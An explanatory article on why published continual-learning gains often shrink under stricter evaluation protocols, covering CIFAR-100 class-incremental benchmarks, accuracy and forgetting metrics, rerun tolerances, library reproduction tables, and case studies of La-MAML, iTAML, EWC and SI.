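# Reproducing published continual-learning results: why reported gains shrink under stricter protocols

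## What a continual-learning paper measures, and three ways its gain can shrink

In machine learning, continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. An image classifier might train first on fish and flowers, then on furniture, then on vehicles, and it should still recognise fish at the end. Neural networks do badly at this because training on new tasks changes the weights that earlier tasks relied on. Accuracy on the earlier tasks then drops, often to almost nothing. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they measure forgetting as the fall in accuracy on an earlier task after the model trains on later ones.

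*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the first demonstrations of catastrophic forgetting to 1989 and 1990, when McCloskey and Cohen, and separately Ratcliff, trained small networks on one set of data and then on another. The many small weight changes did not cancel out, although Geoffrey Hinton and coauthors had guessed a few years earlier that they mostly would and that the forgetting might therefore be mild. The network's size was not the cause, since the same network can learn both sets when the examples are mixed together. Companies mostly avoid the problem by retraining the whole network from scratch on old and new data, which is expensive, and a good continual-learning method would save that expense.

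Papers now report many different methods as the best available. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, find this unsurprising, because papers differ in small but important details of evaluation even when they use the same dataset. Together, these details make up the protocol: the data, the task order, the task labels, the tuning, the computation, the memory and the metric. When another team tightens the protocol, the reported gain often shrinks. It can shrink in several ways, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the original number was produced.

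### Building the benchmark

Image classification is still the main testing ground for continual learning, as *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) notes, and CIFAR-100 is a common choice of data. The computer scientist Alex Krizhevsky created it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. It holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, from apples to worms, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. A standard benchmark takes five steps from there:

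1. Shuffle the 100 classes with a random seed and cut the list into ten groups of ten. Each group is a task, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.
2. Train the model on task 1 and test it on task 1's test images.
3. Take away the training images of task 1, except any that the protocol lets the method keep. Train the same model on task 2, then test it on tasks 1 and 2.
4. Continue to task 10, testing after each task on every task so far. The last test covers all 10,000 test images.
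5. Repeat with other class orders and report the mean and the spread.

Each run produces a triangular table of 55 accuracies. The procedure comes from *iCaRL* (2016), which introduced both the benchmark and a method of the same name when the field had no agreed protocol. Its CIFAR-100 experiments used steps of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, with ten class orders for each step size.

Experiments with the same benchmark name can use different protocols, though. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* also contains an experiment called class-incremental CIFAR-100, which adds five new classes at a time, but at every step the network trains on all the data from all the classes so far. The experiment tests whether a network keeps its ability to learn, so its accuracies don't belong in a comparison of methods for reducing forgetting.

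A method's exemplar memory is the set of images it may keep. iCaRL stores at most 2,000 images, or 200 per class after the first task and 20 per class after the tenth. Other protocols allow 20 per class from the start and let the memory grow. Both rules end with 2,000 images, but Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Class-incremental learning* that one simple method finished at 37.9% under the fixed total and 34.6% under the growing one.

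Protocols also differ in how many times the model may train on its current data. In offline continual learning, it makes many passes over each task (70 in iCaRL). In online continual learning, it makes a single pass in small batches. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a software library that reimplements 19 methods, follows a common online convention of one pass in batches of ten images, which gives 500 weight updates for a CIFAR-100 task of ten classes.

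### What the test reveals about the task

The same ten tasks can pose three different problems, depending on what the model knows when the test image arrives.

In the task-incremental setting, the model receives each test photograph along with its task number, say task 4, and picks one of the ten classes in that task. In the class-incremental setting, it receives only the photograph and must pick among all the classes so far, which is all 100 by the end. Older papers often call these multi-head and single-head evaluation, after the output layers they use.

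In the domain-incremental setting, the model also isn't told which task an input comes from, but the set of possible answers stays the same. Learning to drive in sunshine, then in rain, then in snow is an example. CIFAR-100 fits this setting awkwardly. Van de Ven and coauthors had to give every task the same ten output labels, so the first class of task 1 and the first class of task 4 counted as one answer. They concede that benchmarks made by splitting up classes are less intuitive in this setting.

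Class-incremental learning is usually the hardest, because the model has to separate classes it was never trained on together. For example, a network trained to tell a trout from a bus, and a shark from a lamp, has not been trained to tell a trout from a shark.

### The methods and their two reference points

Most published methods belong to one of five families, or combine several of them:

- Penalties on weight change make it costly to move the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the usual example.
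- Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the training on the new one.
- Distillation compares the network with its own earlier version and penalises differences between their outputs.
- Network growth adds new parts for each task and typically freezes the old ones.
- Prompts and adapters are small trainable additions to a pretrained model, a network that someone has already trained on a large dataset; most or all of its own weights stay fixed.

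iCaRL, for instance, combines replay with distillation.

Two simple procedures serve as reference points for judging these methods. Sequential fine-tuning trains on each task in turn and does nothing to prevent forgetting. Joint training uses the data of all tasks at once, which continual learning rules out. In the class-incremental CIFAR-100 runs of van de Ven and colleagues, fine-tuning ended at 7.7% accuracy and joint training at 49.8%.

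The low figure can be explained by how a fine-tuned network labels images. In the iCaRL experiments, the fine-tuned network gave every test image a label from the last batch of classes. With ten equal tasks, such a network cannot exceed 10%, because nine tenths of the test images belong to other classes. It scores 7.7% if it gets 77% of the last task right. Experience replay, the plain form of replay, reached 37.6% in the same comparison with 100 stored images per class. That is about 71% of the way from fine-tuning to joint training, which is more informative than the 37.6% alone.

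Neither reference point applies across papers. Joint training reached 68.6% in iCaRL's experiments, with a 32-layer network, and 49.8% in the 2022 comparison, with a smaller network whose frozen early layers had been pretrained on the related dataset CIFAR-10. A final accuracy of 45% would be far below joint training in iCaRL's experiments but close to it in the 2022 comparison. Joint training is also not a strict upper limit. In the task-incremental version of the 2022 comparison, a method called brain-inspired replay reached 79.1%, slightly above joint training's 78.8%.

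### Three metrics and a table where the winner changes

Write a(t, j) for the accuracy on task j's test images after the model has trained on tasks 1 to t, and T for the number of tasks. The accuracy at stage t is the mean over the tasks so far:

A(t) = (a(t,1) + a(t,2) + … + a(t,t)) / t

Final accuracy is this mean after the last task, A(T). When all tasks have equally many test images, it equals the plain accuracy over all classes. Average accuracy is the mean over all stages:

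average accuracy = (A(1) + A(2) + … + A(T)) / T

The usual formula for forgetting comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. For each earlier task, take the best accuracy at any stage before the last and subtract the accuracy at the end:

forgetting of task j = (highest a(t, j) for t < T) − a(T, j)

The mean over the T − 1 earlier tasks gives one number for the method. Here are two invented methods, P and Q, on three tasks, in per cent:

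| After training on | P, task 1 | P, task 2 | P, task 3 | P, mean | Q, task 1 | Q, task 2 | Q, task 3 | Q, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | – | – | 90 | 78 | – | – | 78 |
| Task 2 | 70 | 80 | – | 75 | 66 | 70 | – | 68 |
| Task 3 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 64 |

A paper could truthfully present either P or Q as the better method, depending on the metric. Q has higher final accuracy, 64 to 60. P has higher average accuracy, (90 + 75 + 60) / 3 = 75 against (78 + 68 + 64) / 3 = 70. Q forgets less, losing 16 points on task 1 and 6 on task 2, a mean of 11, while P lost 50 and 30, a mean of 40.

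The ranking of real methods can also depend on the metric. In the single-pass CIFAR-100 runs of Li and colleagues, iCaRL beat GPM, a method that restricts the direction of weight updates, on final accuracy by 16.2% to 13.4%, but GPM led on average accuracy by 22.5% to 19.7%. Both gaps are about 2.8 points, and the reported spread is under 1.7 points for either method.

Average accuracy also includes the easy early stages, so it isn't comparable to a final accuracy. With CIFAR-100 in two steps of 50 classes, iCaRL's average accuracy was 68.6%, the same as joint training's accuracy on all 100 classes. Half of iCaRL's average comes from the first step, when there were fewer classes to confuse and nothing yet to forget, so its accuracy on all 100 was almost certainly below 68.6%. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (2018) leaves the first stage out of the average for this kind of reason. Under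 that rule, P's lead over Q drops from 5 points to 1.5 (67.5 against 66), even though the models are the same.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. Li and colleagues use "average accuracy" for the mean over stages, as defined above. Masana and colleagues use it for the mean over tasks at a single stage, which after the last task is the final accuracy. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) also uses it for the final accuracy, and calls the mean over stages "average incremental accuracy". The sign of forgetting varies too. *Continual-NExT* (2026) subtracts the best earlier accuracy from the final one, so a loss is negative. Anyone combining numbers from several papers in one table therefore has to match them by formula rather than by name.

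Forgetting needs the most care of the three. Before Chaudhry and colleagues, *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) reported backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on a task with the accuracy right after training on it. Suppose accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Backward transfer is a loss of 0.2, from 0.7 to 0.5. The formula with the maximum gives 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5, because it also counts the loss of the 0.1 that task 1 gained from later training.

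A model can also score well on forgetting by never learning much. For example, a network frozen after task 1 has zero forgetting. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, which is a jointly trained model's accuracy on the newest task minus the continual model's accuracy on it. If joint training reaches 92% on task 3 in the table, P's intransigence is 2 points and Q's is 26. Part of Q's low forgetting comes from having learned less in the first place.

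In the class-incremental setting, the model chooses among ten classes after task 1 and among a hundred after task 10. Accuracy on task 1 would therefore fall even if the network had kept everything it knew about those ten classes, and the formula would count the whole fall as forgetting. Masana and colleagues use accuracy as their main metric because of this problem. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) similarly argues that the measure cannot separate real forgetting from confusion between similar classes.

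### Running it again, or testing it differently

A rerun repeats an experiment under its original protocol, while a re-evaluation tests a published method under a different protocol, usually a stricter one. People call both "reproducing" a result, although they test different things.

Li and colleagues reran iCaRL on CIFAR-100, in ten steps of ten classes with 2,000 stored images, and got an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 64.1% in the original paper. In their single-pass protocol, the same method averaged 19.7%. The rerun is good evidence that the published figure is right. The single-pass result does not contradict that figure, because the original paper never described what happens after one pass, but it does limit how far the figure generalizes.

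A rerun that misses the published result by a wide margin is more serious and harder to interpret. The original result or the new code may be wrong, or the paper may have left out an important setting.

### Three ways to shrink

Suppose a paper reports 60% accuracy for a new method, 55% for an older one and 40% for a simple baseline. Another team then repeats the comparison under a different protocol. The invented numbers below show three possible results, each in isolation. The margin is the new method's accuracy minus the baseline's under the same protocol.

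| Protocol | Baseline | Rival | New method | Margin | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 55 | 60 | 20 | New method |
| Harder problem | 20 | 35 | 40 | 20 | New method |
| Better baseline | 55 | 57 | 60 | 5 | New method |
| Better rival | 40 | 63 | 60 | 20 | Rival |

A lower score alone does not show that a claim was wrong. With the harder problem, the new method loses a third of its accuracy, but everything else falls by the same 20 points, so the margin and the order stay the same. If the paper claimed that its method beats the baseline by 20 points, that claim still holds. Withholding the task label can have this effect, since a choice among ten classes becomes a choice among a hundred.

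The new method still scores 60% when the baseline improves, but its lead is smaller, so most of the reason to use it is gone. This can happen when someone gives the baseline the same exemplar memory or tunes it as carefully. Comparing the method's old and new scores would not reveal the smaller lead.

With the better rival, the method keeps its accuracy and its margin but is no longer the best. The rival's hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training, may have suited it badly in the original comparison, or the paper may have tuned its own method on the test data. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026), which varies how many layers of the network train, measures changes in ranking with Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of methods that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for an identical ranking and −1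 for a complete reversal. In the table, two pairs keep their order and one swaps, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

Actual re-evaluations are rarely this clear-cut. A harder problem often shrinks the margin too, because it leaves less room for improvement. If joint training reaches only 30% under the new protocol and the baseline gets 20%, a margin of 20 points is practically out of reach for any method. A re-evaluation should therefore report the baseline and joint training under both protocols, along with the method's own scores. The same margin in points can also mean a smaller relative reduction in errors. Going from 40% to 60% accuracy removes a third of the errors, while going from 20% to 40% removes a quarter.

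When the difference between two methods is small, researchers need to check the spread over class orders and random seeds before claiming a new ranking. If two methods are one point apart and each varies by two points between runs, their order may change even under the original protocol.

The raw score still matters. Someone who needs a classifier to work under the stricter conditions will get 40%, whatever the margin, and may reasonably decide that this is too low to be useful.

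## Rerunning a method under its original conditions

A team should rerun a method under its original protocol before testing it under a stricter one. A low score under the stricter protocol may come from the new conditions or from a mistake in the team's implementation. A mistake is much less likely if the same implementation has already matched the published result under the original protocol.

A team can rerun a method with the original code, which checks the published number most directly but carries over any bugs. Or it can reimplement the method from the paper's description, which also tests whether the description is complete.

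### Fixing the conditions

Most of the work happens before the first result comes in:

1. Write down the exact claim: the number, its metric and the margin over a named baseline.
2. Fix the version of the code and of every library it uses.
3. Fix the data split, the class order and the size of the first task.
4. Fix the network, the exemplar memory, the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes.
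5. Choose the random seeds, at least five if the computing budget allows, and note what each seed controls. It may set the initial weights, the order of the images, the order of the classes, or all of these.
6. Set the tolerance, which is the largest gap that will still count as a match.
7. Run every seed, for the method and for at least one baseline, and report all the runs.
8. If the result misses, report the miss before changing any setting, and report retuned results separately.

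Library versions matter because an update can break a result that used to match. *continual-learning-baselines* (2021) is a collection of ready-made experiments from ContinualAI, a non-profit research organisation that also maintains Avalanche, the library they run on. The collection includes a script that searches Avalanche's history for the change that broke a given experiment.

The size of the first task is easy to overlook. The original PASS experiments trained the method on half of the classes before the task sequence began. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim et al., 2022) reports 50.1% for PASS on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with that head start and 33.0% without it. Someone who accidentally left it out would wrongly conclude that the published result does not reproduce.

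### Setting the tolerance

Suppose a paper reports 60% accuracy from a single run, and another team reruns the method with five seeds and gets a mean of 58%. Whether the result failed to reproduce depends on how much accuracy varies between seeds.

If the standard deviation between runs is s, the single published run has variance s² and the mean of five new runs has variance s²/5. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the published run and the new mean has variance 1.2s² and standard deviation √1.2 × s, or about 1.1s. If s is one point, a gap of two points is 1.8 standard deviations, which is unusual but not very surprising. If s is two points, the same gap is less than one standard deviation and is little evidence of a real difference.

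More generally, when the published figure is a mean of m runs and the rerun is a mean of n runs, the difference has this standard deviation:

s × √(1/m + 1/n)

The table gives the chance that a perfectly faithful rerun misses the published accuracy by more than two points. The calculation assumes that accuracies are normally distributed and vary equally in both teams' runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | One published run, five reruns | Five published runs, five reruns |
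|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 point | 7% | 0.2% |
| 2 points | 36% | 11% |
| 3 points | 54% | 29% |

If the paper reports only one run, adding more reruns hardly helps, because they don't reduce the random variation in the published result. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between the published result and the mean of the reruns has a standard deviation of 1.1s with five reruns and about s with a thousand.

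A sensible tolerance is twice the standard deviation of the difference, which accepts about 95% of faithful reruns. With s at two points and a single published run, that is 4.4 points either way. If the paper claims a three-point lead, this tolerance is too wide for the rerun to settle the claim, because the whole lead could disappear and the result would still count as a match.

The tolerance has to come first because almost any set of results looks acceptable with a limit chosen afterwards.

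### What two libraries obtained

In December 2025, Li and colleagues published reruns of all 19 methods in their library, LibContinual. For each method they copied the original task split, network, memory size, learning rate, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and they ran five seeds. They report that most results are within two points of the published figures. Their table has 28 comparisons, because some methods appear with two task splits, and 24 of them are within two points. These are the other four:

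| Method and tasks | Reported | Rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-AML, 20 tasks | 24.30 | 18.07 | −6.23 |
| TRGP, 10 tasks | 74.46 | 78.22 | +3.76 |
| BiC, 5 tasks | 56.69 | 54.09 | −2.60 |
| EWC, 10 tasks | 13.10 | 10.95 | −2.15 |

The number of matches depends heavily on how large a gap is allowed. Three of the 24 matches have gaps between 1.95 and 1.98 points, and a limit of one point would leave only 17.

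If runs vary by one point and every published figure came from a single run, chance alone would make about two of 28 faithful reruns miss by more than two points. Li and colleagues note that some of the original papers did not use several seeds. Chance may therefore be enough to explain the misses for EWC and for BiC, which corrects a classifier's bias towards the newest classes.

A small gap between the published and rerun results can still matter. A network that only predicts classes from the last task can score at most 10%. EWC's published accuracy was 13.1%, but the rerun reached only about 11%, and this two-point drop removed most of the evidence that EWC does anything useful in this setting.

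TRGP, which restricts the direction of weight updates, also failed to match its published result, but by scoring higher in the rerun. The new implementation may be better, or some condition may have become easier without anyone noticing.

ER-AML, a replay method for online learning, is the clearest failure. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied by only about 0.6 points between runs in LibContinual's separate single-pass tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap between the published and rerun results. ContinualAI reran ER-AML on CIFAR-100 and got 0.24, matching its reference value from the original paper. The published figure is therefore probably right, and the problem is more likely to be in LibContinual's version of the method or its settings. A new method compared against that version would appear to gain about six extra points. ER-ACE, which comes from the same paper, led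 ER-AML by 1.5 points in the published figures and by 8.0 in the reruns.

Reruns can reverse a ranking even when each one closely matches the published result. L2P and DualPrompt both add trainable prompts to a pretrained model. L2P led by 83.83% to 83.05% in the published figures, but DualPrompt led by 83.22% to 82.85% in the reruns. Each rerun was within a percentage point of the published result, but L2P's published lead was also less than a point.

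Across all 28 comparisons, 16 reruns were lower than the published figure and 12 were higher, with a mean difference of about −0.35 points. If published figures routinely came from only the luckiest runs, the reruns should be lower more consistently.

ContinualAI keeps a similar table but is less strict about the conditions. It marks an experiment as reproduced when the performance matches the reference, even if the hyperparameters are different. The project started in April 2021, and as of its last update, in February 2024, the table marked 26 of 30 experiments as reproduced and four as not:

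- EWC on Permuted MNIST reached an accuracy of 0.83, against a reference of 0.94. This benchmark uses images of handwritten digits and shuffles their pixels differently for each task.
- Synaptic Intelligence, another penalty on weight change, also reached 0.83 on Permuted MNIST, against 0.95.
- La-MAML reached 0.54 on Tiny ImageNet, against 0.66.
- GSS, a method for choosing which examples to store, reached 0.82 on Split MNIST, against 0.78.

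The first two failures probably have a common cause. Both methods reached the same accuracy on Permuted MNIST, and Synaptic Intelligence matched its reference of 0.97 on Split MNIST, where each task contains different digits. The settings for Permuted MNIST are therefore a more likely cause than the code for either method.

For six of the 26 successes, ContinualAI used the library's own earlier result as the reference, so a match shows only that the library's results have stayed the same. That leaves 20 successes in 24 comparisons with a paper. The pass and fail marks also don't follow a fixed tolerance. ER-ACE passed on CIFAR-10 with 0.45 against a reference of 0.52, while GSS failed with a result four points better than its reference. With a limit of two points, ER-ACE and GEM on Permuted MNIST (0.80 against 0.83) would fail, leaving 18 successes in 24.

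### La-MAML: a rerun that mostly matched

Library tables give only one or two numbers for each rerun. La-MAML (Gupta, Yadav and Paull, 2020) is a more detailed example.

La-MAML trains in two nested loops. The inner loop takes a few gradient steps on new examples. The outer loop then changes the starting weights so that, after such steps, the network does well on both the new examples and a sample of stored ones. La-MAML also learns a separate learning rate for each weight, which rises when the updates for old and new data point in similar directions and falls when they conflict.

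Joseph and Gu (2021), in a reproducibility report also titled *La-MAML*, reran the method with the original code and published hyperparameters. They worked mostly on free online computers, and the experiments took 48 days of computing time, with many running in parallel. The main benchmarks were CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, and TinyImageNet, a set of 200 image classes, split into 40. Each task had five classes, and the model received the task's identity at test time. The table compares the final accuracy of La-MAML with that of iCaRL, one of the stronger baselines.

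| Benchmark | La-MAML, reported | La-MAML, rerun | iCaRL, reported | iCaRL, rerun | Margin, reported | Margin, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, several passes | 70.1 | 71.0 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100, one pass | 61.2 | 60.5 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| TinyImageNet, several passes | 67.0 | 66.0 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| TinyImageNet, one pass | 52.6 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 6.8 | 3.3 |

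La-MAML's rerun accuracy is within one point of the published figure in every row. In the last row, its margin over iCaRL still fell by half, mostly because iCaRL did better than the paper had reported, which rerunning La-MAML alone would not have shown.

The rerun also reproduced La-MAML's speed advantage. On a version of MNIST with rotated digits, an older method called MER took 4.7 times as long as La-MAML in the original experiments and 5.2 times as long in the rerun.

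Other parts of the paper were harder to reproduce, including Sync, a variant with a fixed learning rate in the outer loop. Gupta and colleagues reported 70.5% for Sync on Permuted MNIST, but Joseph and Gu got 59.0% with the published hyperparameters and 67.9% after searching for better ones. Most of the gap therefore came from the hyperparameters, and the published values may not be the ones that produced the published result. Gupta and colleagues built Sync as a weakened version for comparison, so this failure doesn't undermine the main claim. But the first rerun alone would have made La-MAML's design look much more important than it is, because it widened the gap between the two on this benchmark from about 4 points to 15.

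The Meta-BGD baseline was unstable. In the single-pass experiments, two thirds of its runs collapsed to 20% accuracy, chance level for five classes. The original paper had reported 57.4% for it on CIFAR-100 and 50.6% on TinyImageNet.

Joseph and Gu also could not confirm that La-MAML is insensitive to its hyperparameters. When they varied one of them widely, accuracy ranged from 51.6% to 62.0%, a relative drop of 17%. The La-MAML paper claimed a drop of 6%, although Joseph and Gu read about 11% off its graph. The 17% and 6% come from different protocols, because Joseph and Gu used a single pass, which is harder than the paper's several passes. They also could not reproduce a measurement of how well the updates for old and new data agree, because its code was unpublished and the written description did not specify some details.

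Overall, the study found that accuracy on the image benchmarks came within 6% of the published values. *La-MAML*, an online version of the same study on Weights & Biases' experiment-tracking site, says the results "came close to 4%". Both figures describe results already obtained, so neither is a tolerance in the sense of step 6. The conclusion still holds because the margins over older methods are mostly much larger than the gaps between reproduced and published accuracy.

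This rerun also helps to interpret ContinualAI's failure to reproduce La-MAML's result on Tiny ImageNet, where it got 54% against the published 66%. Joseph and Gu got 66.0% with the original code. As with ER-AML, the published number seems sound, and the fault probably lies in one library's version or settings. It takes at least two independent reruns to tell such a fault from an error in the published number.

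### iTAML: a gap of 43 points

The other detailed rerun, of *iTAML* (Rajasegaran, Khan and colleagues, 2020), went badly. The paper had reported large gains in the class-incremental setting with a method that also trains in two nested loops. The way iTAML classifies test images helps explain what happened in the rerun.

The test images arrive in groups, and all the images in a group come from the same task. The model doesn't know which task it is, but it can work this out from the whole group:

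1. For each image, find the highest output among the classes of each task.
2. Add up these outputs over the group, and pick the task with the highest total.
3. Adjust the network briefly on stored examples from that task.
4. Classify each image, choosing only among that task's classes.

For CIFAR-100, the groups had 20 images. This makes a huge difference. Take a model that classifies 35% of single images correctly after ten tasks of ten classes, and suppose that its errors are spread evenly over the other 99 classes. Nine of those classes belong to the correct task, so the model's top choice falls in the correct task with this probability:

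0.35 + 0.65 × 9/99 ≈ 0.41

In a group of 20 images, the model would assign about eight to the correct task and only one or two to each of the others. Rajasegaran and colleagues' formula gives the model a more than 99% chance of identifying the task. It then has to choose among only ten classes instead of a hundred. Real errors are less evenly spread, but the researchers report that iTAML identified the task more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-100.

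*iTAML*, a reproducibility report on the experiment-tracking site Weights & Biases, describes a rerun with the original code. The default hyperparameters gave very poor results, so the rerun used a new hyperparameter search for each dataset. SVHN, in the table below, is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | Reported | Rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.95 | 59.65 | −38.30 |
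| SVHN | 93.97 | 71.24 | −22.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.79 | 34.84 | −42.95 |

The rerun's own CIFAR-100 table gives the published accuracy as 93.97%, but it repeats the SVHN figures by mistake. The correct figure is 77.79%.

Variation between seeds could not plausibly produce gaps this large. For iTAML, the cause may be the group size, a setting that the person rerunning it could not find in the code. If the released code tested images one at a time, the rerun used a much harder protocol than the paper did. Kim and colleagues tested iTAML with one image per group and got 33.5% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, very close to the rerun's 34.8%. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) also describes iTAML as relying on test batches from a single task.

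The missing groups are therefore a good explanation for the CIFAR-100 discrepancy. If they are the cause, the rerun accidentally re-evaluated the method under a different protocol, and the published 77.79% could still be correct under the original one.

Grouping test images doesn't explain the MNIST result nearly as well. Kim and colleagues got 96.0% with iCaRL on MNIST in five tasks, storing 200 images and classifying one test image at a time. iTAML stores 2,000 images, so its 59.65% is surprisingly low even without groups. Something else probably went wrong, either in the released code or in the settings. The original authors had not replied to a question on the code's public page, where other questions about reproducibility had gone unanswered for more than a year.

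Inexperience on the part of the person who did the rerun is a less likely explanation. The code is in an account named joeljosephjin, so its author was probably the same Joel Joseph who had closely matched La-MAML's results.

### Which methods get a rerun

These reruns reproduced most of the published figures, usually to within two points. This is good evidence that continual-learning results are not mostly wrong or fabricated. When a well-known method does badly under a stricter protocol, the change in protocol is usually a more likely explanation than an error in the original number.

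The success rate for the whole field is probably lower, though, because these methods were not chosen at random. Library developers tend to include well-known methods, which often have working code and many users who have already found the bugs, so a method that never worked may be left out. If a developer's first attempt scores ten points too low, they will look for a mistake and fix it, but if it matches the published result, they have little reason to keep looking. These practices are good for building a library, and Li and colleagues present their table as a check on their software, but they make the table a less reliable estimate of how often published results hold up.

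Kim and colleagues wanted to compare their own methods with 14 earlier ones, using the official code. For one of the 14, nobody had released the code, and they could not get two others to run on their machines, so they copied the published results for all three. A table of reruns would leave out methods like these instead of listing them as failures.

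## Removing hints about which task a test input comes from

A result can be reproduced faithfully and still depend on information that the model won't have when deployed. The usual example is the task number, which the model receives with every test image in the task-incremental setting. Some hints are harder to spot because the model isn't given a task label. For example, if each test batch contains images from only one task, the model can use the batch to identify the task.

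### How the task number narrows the choice

Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. A network with a separate output layer for each task has five pairs of outputs. The program uses the task number to select one pair and ignores the other eight outputs.

Suppose a network that has finished all five tasks receives an image of a 1, and its output is 0.5 for the digit 0, 2.1 for 1, 5.2 for 9, and less than 5 for every other digit. If the program uses the fact that the image belongs to the first task, it compares only the outputs for 0 and 1 and correctly answers 1. Otherwise, with the same weights and outputs, it compares all ten digits and answers 9.

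With ten classes split into five tasks of two, guessing gives 1/2 = 50% accuracy with the task number and 1/10 = 10% without it. For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the figures are 10% and 1%. In the five-task case, a network that is perfect on the last task but has forgotten the others would score (100 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 60% with the task number, because it would still guess right on half of the older images. Without the task number, it would label every image 8 or 9 and score (100 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 20%.

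| Setting | Question about an image of a 1 | Chance | Only the last task remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Is it 0 or 1? | 50% | 60% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it even or odd? | 50% | 60% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 10% | 20% |

### The critiques of 2018 and 2019

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced Split MNIST in their 2017 paper on Synaptic Intelligence (SI), using a separate output layer for each task. Published results on weight penalties such as SI soon conflicted. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, did well in some experiments and failed badly in others.

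Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, blamed the experimental design. They asked for evaluations in which later tasks resemble earlier ones, all tasks share outputs, the model gets no task label at test time, it cannot retrain freely on old data, and there are more than two tasks. They wrote that no weight-penalty method had yet done well under all five conditions.

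Their experiments compared EWC and a related Bayesian method with generative replay. All the methods did well on split MNIST with a separate output layer for each task. When the tasks shared an output layer, EWC and the Bayesian method recognised only the digits from the latest task, while generative replay was nearly perfect.

In another experiment, Farquhar and Gal isolated the effect of the label. They trained the networks with shared outputs, exactly as in the version where the penalties had failed, but at test time they masked every output except those of the correct task. All the methods succeeded again, so the label at test time was enough to hide the failure. Switching to Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, did not expose the failure either, so using a harder dataset can't replace removing the label.

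*Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, September 2018) set out the three settings. A month later, *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presented a similar scheme, developed independently. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) gave a fuller comparison, and its 2022 journal version added CIFAR-100.

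Van de Ven and Tolias also warn against judging a protocol by its output layer alone. A network can have one shared output layer and still use the task number elsewhere. Context-dependent gating, for instance, switches off a different random set of hidden units for each task, so it needs the task number to make any prediction. Anyone checking a method should therefore search its prediction code for every use of the task number.

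### EWC and SI with and without the label

In their 2019 comparison, Van de Ven and Tolias used the same small network for every method and reported each accuracy as a mean over 20 runs. They used a grid search to choose the strength of the EWC and SI penalties.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
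| EWC | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| SI | 99.09 | 65.36 | 19.99 |
| Deep generative replay | 99.50 | 95.72 | 90.79 |
| Joint training | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |

When the network is given the task number at test time, EWC closes 92% of the accuracy gap between fine-tuning and joint training. It closes 12% in the domain-incremental setting and about 0.1% in the class-incremental setting. In the class-incremental setting, both penalty methods end up at 20% accuracy, as expected of a network that knows only the last two digits it was trained on.

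Removing the task number lowered every score and changed how the methods compare. EWC's margin over fine-tuning shrank from 11.5 points to 0.1, while generative replay's grew from 12.3 points to 70.9. With the task number, EWC and generative replay are less than a point apart, so a reader could reasonably conclude that either method is good enough.

Other comparisons gave similar results. Hsu and colleagues got 19.80% for EWC and 19.67% for SI in the class-incremental setting. With the task number, EWC reached 97.70%, but fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent reached 97.98%, so a penalty had almost no room to improve on it in this version of the benchmark. In the 2022 journal version, van de Ven and colleagues got 20.64% for EWC and 21.20% for SI, against 19.89% for fine-tuning.

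CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern. In the 2022 runs, EWC's accuracy fell from 76.34% with the task number to 8.24% without it, compared with 7.71% for fine-tuning without it. Masana and colleagues trained a different network from scratch, and EWC's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 13.1%.

### Why a weight penalty fails

EWC adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

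Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the network's predictions on that task depend on the weight. The sum runs over all weights, with a separate sum for each earlier task. The hyperparameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. SI uses a similar penalty but estimates the importance of each weight during training.

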